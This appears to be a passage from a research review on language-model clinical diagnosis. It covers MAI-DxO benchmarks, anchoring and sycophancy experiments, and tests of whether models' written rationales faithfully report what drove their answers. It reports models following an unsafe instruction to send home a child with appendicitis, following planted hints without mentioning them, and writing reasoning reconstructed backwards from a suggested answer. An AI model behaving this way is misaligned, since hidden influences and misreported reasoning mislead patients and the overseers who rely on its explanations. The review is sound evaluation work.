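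Medical questions are often more like the test of 1, 3, 5, as with finding 2 in the invented patient. To tell whether a model's questions are biased towards its first diagnosis, researchers need to compare them with other questions it could have asked, as Kesmen and colleagues did with the tree.

### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO adds structure around a language model, and its test included physicians. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) describes it as a panel of AI doctors who each propose a diagnosis, then go through tests, discussion and checking before the system gives a final answer. The system also estimates how much each test would cost and how useful it would be. Microsoft evaluated it on SDBench, which contains 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that require gathering evidence step by step.

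The first results appeared in a 2025 preprint. Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) compares the system's top score of 85.5% with an average of 20% for 21 experienced physicians. *Science* published a peer-reviewed version on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

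| Version and cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 304 journal cases | Up to 85.5% | 20% |
| *Science*, 304 journal cases, physicians without reference material | 83% | 22% |
| *Science*, 304 journal cases, physicians with textbooks and web search | 83% | 36% |
| *Science*, US emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

Physicians who could use textbooks and search the web did 14 percentage points better than those who couldn't, which narrows the system's lead from 61 points to 47. The physicians were generalists, and 박 cites the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases this hard. The lead was 33 points on the emergency admissions, which are presumably closer to ordinary hospital work.

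Microsoft says MAI-DxO also avoids unnecessary tests, cutting the estimated cost of a diagnosis to between a third and a half of the cost with existing systems. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the research used simulations, so the savings depend on how realistic the prices and simulated test results are.

The accuracy figures show that a system built on language models can gather enough evidence to solve most of a set of very hard cases. They are weaker evidence about how the model inside it reasons. The panel states its diagnoses in text before any debate, so the language model doesn't have to track the candidates internally. The journal cases were also already published, so the model may have seen some of them in training. OncoRounds avoided this problem by using newly written patient cases.

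The panel's contribution is also unclear. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that performance depends heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains are limited in emergencies. A strong model might therefore have done nearly as well on the emergency cases without the panel. Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test the system on real patients and compare its recommendations with their doctors' recommendations.

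## Whether models cling to a first diagnosis or stop too soon

Researchers can study how models use evidence, separately from how they gather it, by supplying the evidence themselves and changing one thing at a time. They remove the correct answer from a list, add a single fact, have a doctor or patient suggest a diagnosis, or move a misleading clue from the start of a case to the end. In these tests, models make many errors that look like anchoring or premature closure. They also make the opposite error, giving up correct diagnoses for no medical reason.

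### Questions with no correct answer

Handler and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which comes from US licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which comes mostly from African medical schools. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions and told five models they could decline to answer. The models still chose an option on about 70% of the questions that had no correct one. This fell to about 48% when the researchers used a more cautious prompt, telling the models to decline unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. On the intact questions, the cautious prompt lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point for four of the models, and by more for Grok 3.

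The researchers also tested the models on open-ended questions: 861 from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 191 adversarial queries that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often the models answered when they shouldn't have, first with the basic prompt and then with the cautious one.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
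|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 64%, then 42% | 21%, then 16% | 74%, then 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 81%, then 65% | 25%, then 19% | 59%, then 51% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 75%, then 29% | 24%, then 16% | 90%, then 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 55%, then 48% | 34%, then 28% | 77%, then 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 78%, then 53% | 45%, then 38% | 91%, then 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst when the correct option was missing and best on the adversarial queries, so the tests probably don't measure a single tendency. On HealthBench, the models answered too readily 30% of the time on average. When a question lacked important context, the rate was 81% if the question seemed low-risk and 19% if it seemed urgent. GPT-5.4 graded the open-ended answers, including its own, but its grades mostly matched those of a second grader, Claude Opus 4.7.

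All of this measures how models answer without adequate grounds, which is a broader problem than clinical premature closure. One adversarial query described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. They were following an unsafe instruction, and failing to consider the right disease can't explain their answers.

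A model can also weigh the candidates well and still fail the multiple-choice test. Suppose the invented patient's options include B and C but not A. If the model assumes that one of the listed options must be right, as is true of nearly every exam question, the probability of B rises from 30% to 75%. It would then choose B because it misunderstood the test, even though it judged the patient correctly. Asking the same question without options would help, because a model that answers "A" hasn't settled on B.

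An earlier test replaced the correct option with "none of the above" or similar. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns*, some models' accuracy fell from 80% to 42%, but models trained to reason lost much less than general-purpose ones. If the models had lacked medical knowledge, they should have done badly on the original questions too.

### Written lists and internal ones

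Rao and colleagues claim that models settle on a diagnosis too early. They tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, asking first for a differential diagnosis, then for a final diagnosis after the test results. Their evidence is that the models failed more than 80% of the differential questions but less than 40% of the final ones, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

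The gap is much smaller when partly correct answers earn some credit, with the models scoring about 21 percentage points higher on final diagnoses than on differentials. Requiring a perfect answer widens the gap because questions with several correct options are harder to answer perfectly. For example, a model that independently judges each of eight options correctly 90% of the time will get all eight right only 43% of the time. The differential questions also came before most of the evidence, so they would be harder for anyone.

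Results look very different under a more lenient measure. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) counted only whether a model's list included the correct diagnosis, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5, a 2025 model, listed the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time without written reasoning and up to 82.5% with it.

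Neither measure shows how many candidates a model represents internally. Convention partly determines which diseases belong on a list, and a model may leave out a disease that it represents as unlikely. In the pregnancy case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for gallbladder disease while its answer mentioned only a symptom of preeclampsia. A model can also write a long list of textbook causes without comparing them. To test whether a poor list reflects poor internal weighing, researchers could look for representations of the missing diseases in the model's internal states and check whether suppressing those representations changes its next question or final diagnosis.

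### One new fact

In medicine, script concordance questions test whether people revise a judgment by the right amount. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and one new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

The questions have no single correct answer. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the distribution of their answers determines the score. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes this scoring for a test with a panel of 13 geriatricians. The usual method divides the number of experts who chose an answer by the number who chose the most popular one. If eight of the 13 choose 0, four choose +1 and one chooses +2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.125 points.

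In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues published the largest such test of language models in *NEJM AI*, with 750 questions from ten sets. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores for five of the ten models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models often matched medical students but not senior residents or attending physicians. The paper found that models trained to reason "underused the 0 response" (quoted in Pittman, *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*) and chose the extremes too often. About 30% of the questions contained a fact that should have changed nothing, and the models treated it as significant around 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*.

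These models changed their estimates too readily, which is the reverse of anchoring. A model that clung to its first diagnosis would choose 0 too often. Training to reason may have made the problem worse, since three of the reasoning models scored below GPT-4o, which doesn't have that training. But o3, which does, scored highest, so the training can't be the whole explanation.

The scoring may exaggerate the weakness. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that a person can inflate their score by answering 0 every time. A model that almost never answers 0 is therefore at a disadvantage, regardless of its medical knowledge. The line between 0 and +1 is also vague. For the invented patient, finding 1 raises the probability of A from 60% to 64%. An expert might reasonably call that no change, while a model that did the calculation might answer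 +1 and lose marks. But this can't explain why the models chose −2 and +2 so often.

Asking a model what a fact changes may suggest that the fact changes something. In October 2026, Zeng and Zhang, in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, instead had a model estimate a patient's risk before and after they added a neutral fact. The estimates of Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model, didn't change. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but models evidently don't treat every new fact as important.

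### An earlier estimate in the prompt

Zeng and Zhang's main experiments tested how much a model relies on its own earlier judgment. They used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At six-hour intervals, the model estimated the chance that the patient would need one within a day. It made each estimate twice, once from the current data alone and once with its previous assessment added. Including the previous assessment made the estimate less accurate 46% of the time and more accurate 30% of the time.

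The patient's condition was also changing, so that result alone doesn't show that the earlier assessment was given too much weight. The researchers therefore ran two controlled experiments on Qwen3-8B. In one, they kept the previous assessment the same and changed the new evidence. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 percentage points on average, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how far each estimate could rise or fall. In the other, they kept the evidence the same and changed the previous estimate from 10% to 90%, which raised the new estimate by 26 points.

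The earlier estimate influenced the later one, but the model also responded strongly to new evidence. Some influence is reasonable, since an earlier assessment may reflect information missing from the current data, and nothing available to the model showed that the researchers had made up the number.

The model was also very bad at the task, with an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing. The average squared error of its estimates was 0.281 without the earlier assessment and 0.284 with it, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. It is reasonable for a model that can hardly interpret the data to rely on a number it is given. Warning the model that the earlier assessment might be wrong reduced the assessment's influence by about 1.3 points but made the estimates slightly less accurate. Zeng and Zhang say their results shouldn't be interpreted as human-like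 anchoring.

### When a doctor suggests a diagnosis

People have tested models with misleading suggestions for several years. BiasMedQA, a 2024 benchmark, imitated human biases by adding sentences to exam questions, such as a colleague's opinion or a mention of a recent patient with a similar disease. It tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer ones have since replaced. Models may make such errors because they learn human biases from their training text, a hypothesis that PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* attributes to Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier. But a model that accepts a colleague's opinion may just be deferring to the colleague.

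Lopez and colleagues' study is more informative because it included both good and bad suggestions. They tested 21 versions of eight models from 2024 and 2025, with various levels of written reasoning. Compared with working alone, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when they saw a doctor's list that included it, and 5.4 points less often when they saw one that left it out. The effect of bad lists ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some of the benefit of good lists must come from copying, because the correct answer was on them.

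The researchers then had a doctor argue against the model's chosen diagnosis. The doctor argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible but incorrect one if it was right.

| Model | Changed to the correct diagnosis | Changed to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no written reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, most written reasoning | 26% | 6% |
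| Qwen3-80B, with written reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost any argument, while Qwen3 rejected nearly all of them. When GPT-5 wrote the most reasoning, it kept a wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time, even though the correct one was on its list and the doctor had argued for it. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model holding on to its first choice.

This may not be anchoring, however. The doctor added an argument but no new findings, and a model that had already considered the findings at length had less reason to change its diagnosis. With the most reasoning, GPT-5 was also about four times as likely to change its diagnosis after a correct argument as after an incorrect one, compared with about twice as likely without reasoning. The percentages behind these ratios come from different cases, so the comparison is rough.

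Adding a sentence in which the doctor admitted being unsure removed most or all of the harm that bad lists did to the models' own lists. The medical facts were the same, so much of the harm apparently came from trust in the doctor. That trust isn't necessarily irrational, since a confident specialist is usually worth listening to. The models also responded to the quality of the argument. In 20 of the 21 versions, they were more likely to accept a plausible wrong diagnosis than an implausible one. Unusually, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted wrong diagnoses more often when the doctor gave no reasons (74%) than when the doctor gave them (43%).

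### When a patient disagrees

A patient's opinion about the diagnosis usually carries less weight than a doctor's. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model read the full case and listed five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then replied three times without adding any symptoms. In most conversations, the patient believed they had a particular condition, either a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or a disease the researchers had made up.

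The models adopted the patient's mistaken diagnosis 23% of the time, and 32% of the time when it was a close alternative. The newest models adopted the close alternative less often, Claude Sonnet 5 in 11% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. Sonnet 5 never accepted a made-up disease, while Gemma-3-27B, a 2025 model, accepted it half the time.

The study included two control conditions. In one, the patient asked a neutral follow-up question. In the other, the patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting an alternative. On average, mild doubt changed the leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. Most of the patients who named a disease changed it less often, so the disagreement seems to have mattered more than the disease the patient suggested. Only a patient who claimed to have a rare disease and a history of being dismissed by doctors had a bigger effect, at 86%.

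Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. It fits neither of the main views of how models diagnose. On the early-commitment view, a model should have kept its diagnosis, and on the internal-weighing view, it should hardly have changed its estimates, because it had received almost no new information. The models had already written down four alternatives, so they could switch diagnoses without having kept any of them active internally.

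Some of GPT-5.6 Luna's changes reflected unstable answers rather than sycophancy, since it dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain even when the patient asked only a neutral question. Changing a wrong diagnosis can also be an improvement, but every model became less accurate on the exam questions, where the models were usually right at first. With a close alternative, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points for both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, and GPT-5's results with doctors suggest that written reasoning could make a big difference.

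In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated a patient who left nothing out but emphasized whatever supported a mistaken belief and played down the rest. Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points, least for Gemini 1.5 Pro and most for GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old models.

The fall in accuracy is much better evidence that the patient influenced the models than the share of errors that matched the patient's belief. That share was more than a third for each model, which the researchers say shows systematic conformity. But each question had only three wrong options, so random errors would match the patient's belief a third of the time. The patient's belief was also the most tempting wrong option, so models would choose it more often anyway.

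When a separate model, o1-mini, made the diagnosis from the transcript, it recovered much of the lost accuracy. The transcript therefore contained enough evidence to reach the right answer more often than the original model did. o1-mini may have done better because a model judges better when it hasn't been talking to the patient, or just because o1-mini reasons better. Giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the original model would separate these explanations.

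### Telling the causes apart

Reviewers often attribute a model's error to a bias after reading its explanation, but that label doesn't identify the cause. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), two doctors classified GPT-5.2's errors on a British medical exam, of which there were only 46 in 1,158 answers. In one example from the study's guide, a patient with epilepsy collapses, and a heart tracing shows a serious electrical fault. Under the guide, a model that diagnoses a seizure counts as anchored on the epilepsy, but it might give the same answer because it doesn't know what the tracing means.

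Changing the test in a specific way can separate the possible causes.

| Possible cause | What to change | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Make the speaker less certain, or remove the opinion | The error becomes less common |
| Test format | Ask the same question without options | The error disappears |
| Long context | Put the same evidence in one short message | The error becomes less common |
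| Missing knowledge | Ask separately which findings distinguish the diseases | The error occurs mostly where the model doesn't know |
| Anchoring | Reverse the order of the findings | The answer favors whichever disease the early findings suggested |

The evidence for deference is strong. Manoranjan and colleagues changed models' diagnoses without adding medical information, and Lopez and colleagues reduced the harm by making the doctor less certain. Long context seems to matter less, at least in short consultations. In Zuo and colleagues' study, accuracy in an ordinary three-round conversation was within six percentage points of accuracy on a single question.

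Missing knowledge probably contributes too. In Manoranjan and colleagues' conversations with a close alternative, MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis 48% of the time, compared with 79% for Gemma-3-27B, the general model it is based on. MedGemma's extra medical training may have given it better reasons to keep a correct diagnosis, but it could also have made the model less inclined to agree with patients.

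Reversing the order of the findings is the most direct test of anchoring, because the evidence stays the same and nobody offers an opinion. Suppose the invented patient has finding 1 but not finding 2. A model that has learned only that finding 1 is present should rate A most likely, at 64%. If it has learned only that finding 2 is absent, it should rate B most likely, at 52%. Once it has learned both facts, in either order, the probabilities should be 38% for A, 51% for B and 11% for C. An anchored model would choose A more often when finding 1 came first, while a model that gave too much weight to the latest fact would choose A more often when finding 1 came last.

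Zeng and Zhang cite earlier work in which models' performance depended on the order of clinical information, but their own experiments don't reverse that order. Kesmen and colleagues report a related result for patients with two diseases, in which GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, more often named the disease described in the opening complaint. However, the model also chose its own questions, so the opening complaint may have affected which evidence it collected as well as how it interpreted that evidence.

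Al Essa and colleagues gave medical students cases with a misleading feature at the beginning or the end. The same experiment would work for models with few changes. Researchers could also ask half of the models for a provisional diagnosis partway through each case. If the position of the misleading feature mattered only for those models, the likely cause would be the written diagnosis, not the early findings themselves.

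## Whether the stated rationale reports what produced the diagnosis

A model can adopt a diagnosis because a doctor or patient suggested it and still write a convincing medical explanation for it. To test whether such explanations report what produced the diagnosis, researchers remove evidence, add misleading hints and trace the model's internal computation.

### Plausible, correct and faithful

In one exam question, a six-month-old boy has had repeated bacterial infections. He has light skin and silver hair, and some of his white blood cells contain large pockets full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. A model might give this answer and cite the hair and the blood cells. Its rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing, and correct if those findings point to the disease. It is faithful only if those findings led the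 model to the answer. If the question had also stated which option was right, a model could have copied that option and written the same rationale.

Expert ratings can't establish faithfulness because they don't measure what produced an answer. A logically consistent answer can also be wrong. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an internet forum. On a five-point scale, the models' average ratings for logical consistency were almost identical, between 4.02 and 4.10, while their average ratings for medical accuracy ranged from 3.49 to 4.03.

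### Removing the evidence a model cites

In their other experiments, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, on the same 100 questions from MedQA. In the first experiment, each model answered a question and listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a reason and a phrase copied from the question. The researchers then blacked out one of these phrases in the question and had the model answer again. The answer changed 10% to 12% of the time, depending on the model.

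Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found no clinical study of this kind other than the one by Afolabi and colleagues. The sample prompts show that Afolabi and colleagues removed evidence from the question and let the model write new reasoning, although both papers describe this as removing reasoning steps. The experiment therefore tests whether the answer depends on a particular finding, not whether it depends on the written steps.

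Blacking out a finding can fail to show even whether the model relied on it. In the infant's case, the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence mentioned several hospital stays for "his bacterial infections", so a model that relied on the infections could still have used them.

The same problem arises when different findings support the same diagnosis. Suppose diseases A and B start out equally likely, and a patient has three independent findings that each favor A by 5 to 1. Together they favor A by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1, a probability of 99.2%. With any one finding removed, the odds are still 25 to 1, or 96.2%. A model that weighed all three findings perfectly would still answer A after any one was removed, so the test would count none of them as having mattered. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so even faithful rationales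 could score low. Removing several findings at once would help, as would measuring how far the probability of the answer falls.

The 10% figure could also be too high because the models ran at their default settings, which normally involve some randomness. The researchers don't report how often an answer changed when they repeated a question without removing anything.

In Afolabi and colleagues' own figures, removing steps harmed the answers more often than it improved them. Yet they also conclude the reverse, which they take as a sign that the models composed their reasons after reaching their answers.

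| Model | Accuracy at first | Chance that a removal spoiled a correct answer | Chance that a removal fixed a wrong answer | Accuracy after removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 5% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 11% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 9% | 22% | 84% |

The researchers compared the two middle columns directly, without accounting for the models having far more right answers than wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and eight wrong, so an average removal spoiled about 4.6 right answers and fixed about 2.5 wrong ones. Removals spoiled more answers than they fixed for all three models, as expected if the models were using the evidence they cited.

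### Hints that models follow without mentioning

The strongest evidence of unfaithfulness comes from another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. The table shows the results when that option was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without the hint | Accuracy with the wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
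|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The hint clearly determined most of these answers, but ChatGPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned it in their explanations. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but followed it equally often whether or not it mentioned it.

The researchers asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to discuss the hint. Their program for detecting mentions of the hint searched for particular phrases, so it may have missed some indirect ones. A model that accepts a direct statement about the correct answer may also just be following the user's apparent wishes. These points may explain why the rationales omitted the hint, but a reader would still have been misled about why the model chose its answer.

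An omission is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the hint affected the answer. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples whose correct answer was always option B. The models never mentioned the pattern, but they wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions, so there was hardly any influence to report. Older models were more susceptible. In a similar test by Turpin and colleagues, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern and never mentioned it.

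Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, put misleading hints into general exam questions for 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of trials. The remaining 79% isn't a rate of unfaithfulness, because it includes many trials in which a model ignored the hint and answered correctly.

When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint only when told to look for one. Models instructed in advance to report any hints reported all of them in the main experiment, but in a control test they also reported hints in 68% of questions that had none. A model told to name every diagnosis that influenced it might likewise list diseases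 that did not.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also contains the pregnancy case, shows what an unfaithful rationale can look like from inside. The model had to solve a problem that involved multiplying a cosine by 5, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that this gave 4. The attribution graph showed a different order:

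- Written reasoning: the cosine is 0.8, so the answer is 4.
- Internal computation: the answer should be 4, so the cosine needs to be 0.8.

Barez and colleagues explain that the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. The suggestion therefore affected an intermediate step as well as the conclusion. Someone checking the written multiplication would find no error.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that when the researchers left out the suggestion, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed. In another example, the model added 36 and 59 partly by using memorized patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had added them, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

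Working backwards from a suggested diagnosis could change how a model describes the findings. Suppose a doctor suggests gallbladder disease, and the model then describes a vague stomach ache as typical gallbladder pain. The written reasoning would go from the pain to the diagnosis, but an attribution graph might show that the suggestion had affected how the model interpreted the pain. Kostopoulou and colleagues measured a similar distortion in physicians, who also can't always report what influenced them. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that compares a model's internal reasoning with its written reasoning, so nobody knows how often this happens in medical cases.

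### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues use examples like these to argue that written reasoning alone can't explain a model's behavior. They set four conditions for a faithful rationale:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer really does come from the stated reasoning.
- Completeness: the rationale includes every critical influence on the answer.
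- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary for faithfulness, but soundness shouldn't be one of them. A model can misread a blood test and still report its mistaken reasoning faithfully. They also say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly.

Their main concern is how much other research depends on written reasoning. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and it judged that 217 relied on written reasoning to show how a model works, including 14 of the 35 medical papers. They still consider written reasoning useful for communicating with people and monitoring models, but want researchers to verify it before treating it as an explanation.

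Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a rationale can leave out a hint and still reflect much of the model's reasoning. They asked five open models general knowledge questions, with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When the three smallest models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their rationales did not mention the hint. But when the researchers replaced these rationales with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B, so the written text had contributed to many of the answers.

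They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. For each question, they had one rationale that the model wrote without the hint and another that it wrote with the hint but that didn't mention it. They mixed these with the two versions of the question:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original rationale) − P(hinted answer | original question, original rationale)

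indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, rationale written with hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, original rationale)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it sees neither the hint nor the rationale written with the hint present. If adding only the hint raises this to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If adding only that rationale raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points, so the rationale can push the model towards the hinted answer even without the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions.

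This is good evidence that the models' rationales affected their answers, rather than only justifying answers already reached. But a rationale can affect an answer without revealing what shaped the rationale. If a colleague's suggestion makes a model list only the evidence that a patient's cancer has returned, that list may well lead the model to diagnose cancer. A reader still wouldn't know why the model left out evidence for other diseases.

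Zaman and Srivastava think many omissions occur because a short text can't include everything. To test this, they had each model write many rationales for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one in a given number mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance with 16 rationales was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two small models. For less conspicuous hints, such as a mark next to the suggested option, the chance barely rose as the number of rationales grew.

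The result doesn't help someone who reads a single rationale. It also depends on another model's judgment of whether a rationale mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the mentions that model identified were real. A judge that wrongly found a mention in 5% of rationales would report at least one false mention in 56% of sets of 16. Such errors can't easily explain why the rate rose for one kind of hint and not for others, but they make the exact figures doubtful.

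The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles imply. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful rationale can omit most of the internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all rationales are faithful. They disagree about whether omitting a decisive influence makes a rationale unfaithful or only incomplete. The distinction matters little to a patient whose diagnosis came from an unmentioned hint. It is more useful when a model has weighed several diseases and accurately gives its reasons for the one it chose but doesn't mention the others.

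### Why good rationales accompany good diagnoses

Bassett and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from their study of hospital patients in Johannesburg. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scored both the diagnosis and the clinical reasoning in 3,033 answers. The two scores correlated at 0.85 and never differed by three or more points on a five-point scale. They say this agreement "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

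The correlation between diagnostic accuracy and the reasoning score doesn't show that a rationale reports what produced the diagnosis, because a model that wrote its rationale after choosing the answer would produce the same correlation. The reasoning score measured how well a rationale matched the specialists' explanation. A model that recognized a stroke from a familiar pattern and then listed the textbook evidence for stroke would match the specialists' diagnosis and their explanation. If it wrongly diagnosed a brain tumor and listed the evidence for that, it would score badly on both.

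The scoring method probably strengthened the correlation too. The same three AI models graded both the diagnosis and the reasoning, so their opinion of one could easily have affected their score for the other. According to the paper, these graders never saw the specialists' reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a score for matching it. If they saw only the specialists' diagnoses, they would have had to judge the reasoning largely by whether it fitted the right disease.

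One of the paper's examples shows that a high score can reveal little. A patient had suddenly lost strength on his right side and had trouble speaking. The specialists diagnosed a stroke caused by a blocked artery, partly because a brain scan showed no bleeding. The model gave the right diagnosis but wrote only that the scan "would help rule out haemorrhage", without stating the result. The specialists still gave this reasoning the top score of 5.

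Researchers could test the claim by giving a model a diagnosis, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and asking it only to write the supporting reasoning. If the scores for these rationales were also higher when the diagnosis was right, the correlation would not be evidence of how models diagnose. The same caution applies to the OncoRounds rationale scores, which also tended to be higher for more accurate models.

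### Whether similar patients get similar reasons

If a model diagnosed a certain kind of illness in a consistent way, its rationales for similar patients might follow a similar course. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) looked for this pattern in 750 rationales from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model diagnosed 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts.

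GPT-5.4 turned each rationale into a diagram that linked findings to the diagnoses they supported or opposed. Patel then sorted the cases into 20 groups by organ system and clinical similarity, and scored the similarity of the diagrams from 0 to 1.

| Diagrams compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different cases in the same group | 0.475 |
| Cases in different groups | 0.472 |
| Diagrams with their labels shuffled | 0.466 |
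| The same rationale, converted twice | 0.825 |

The measure isn't sensitive enough to support Patel's conclusion that the models lack the consistent reasoning expected of experts. About 89% of the score came from the general form of the diagrams, such as how often findings supported diagnoses, which was similar for almost all cases. The actual findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3%. An overlap also counted only if the diagrams used the same labels, so "swollen legs" and "leg edema" would not match. Overlap was higher under an alternative measure that allowed for synonyms, but there was still almost no difference between similar and dissimilar cases.

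The study had no clinicians for comparison, so it can't show how consistent experts would have been on these cases. Some inconsistency is also desirable, because kidney disease may have different causes in two patients, and a good diagnostician would then compare different possible causes for each.

Patel collected only one rationale per model for each case and prompt, so the study doesn't show whether a model gives the same reasons when it diagnoses the same patient again. Repeating the same case would test stability more directly, but it wouldn't establish faithfulness, because a model could give the same invented explanation every time.

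A prompt that told models to test their leading diagnosis and then defend or revise it increased explicit comparison between diagnoses in their written responses by 33%. This result doesn't show whether the prompt also changed how the models chose a diagnosis. Testing that would require altering the written comparisons and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

### Diagnoses that appear partway through

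Where a diagnosis appears in the written reasoning might show when the model settled on it. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026, that they had trained further on maternal and child health cases. They gave it 434 cases and let it write up to 3,000 tokens. It gave no usable answer in 94 cases, mostly because it reached the token limit while still reasoning.

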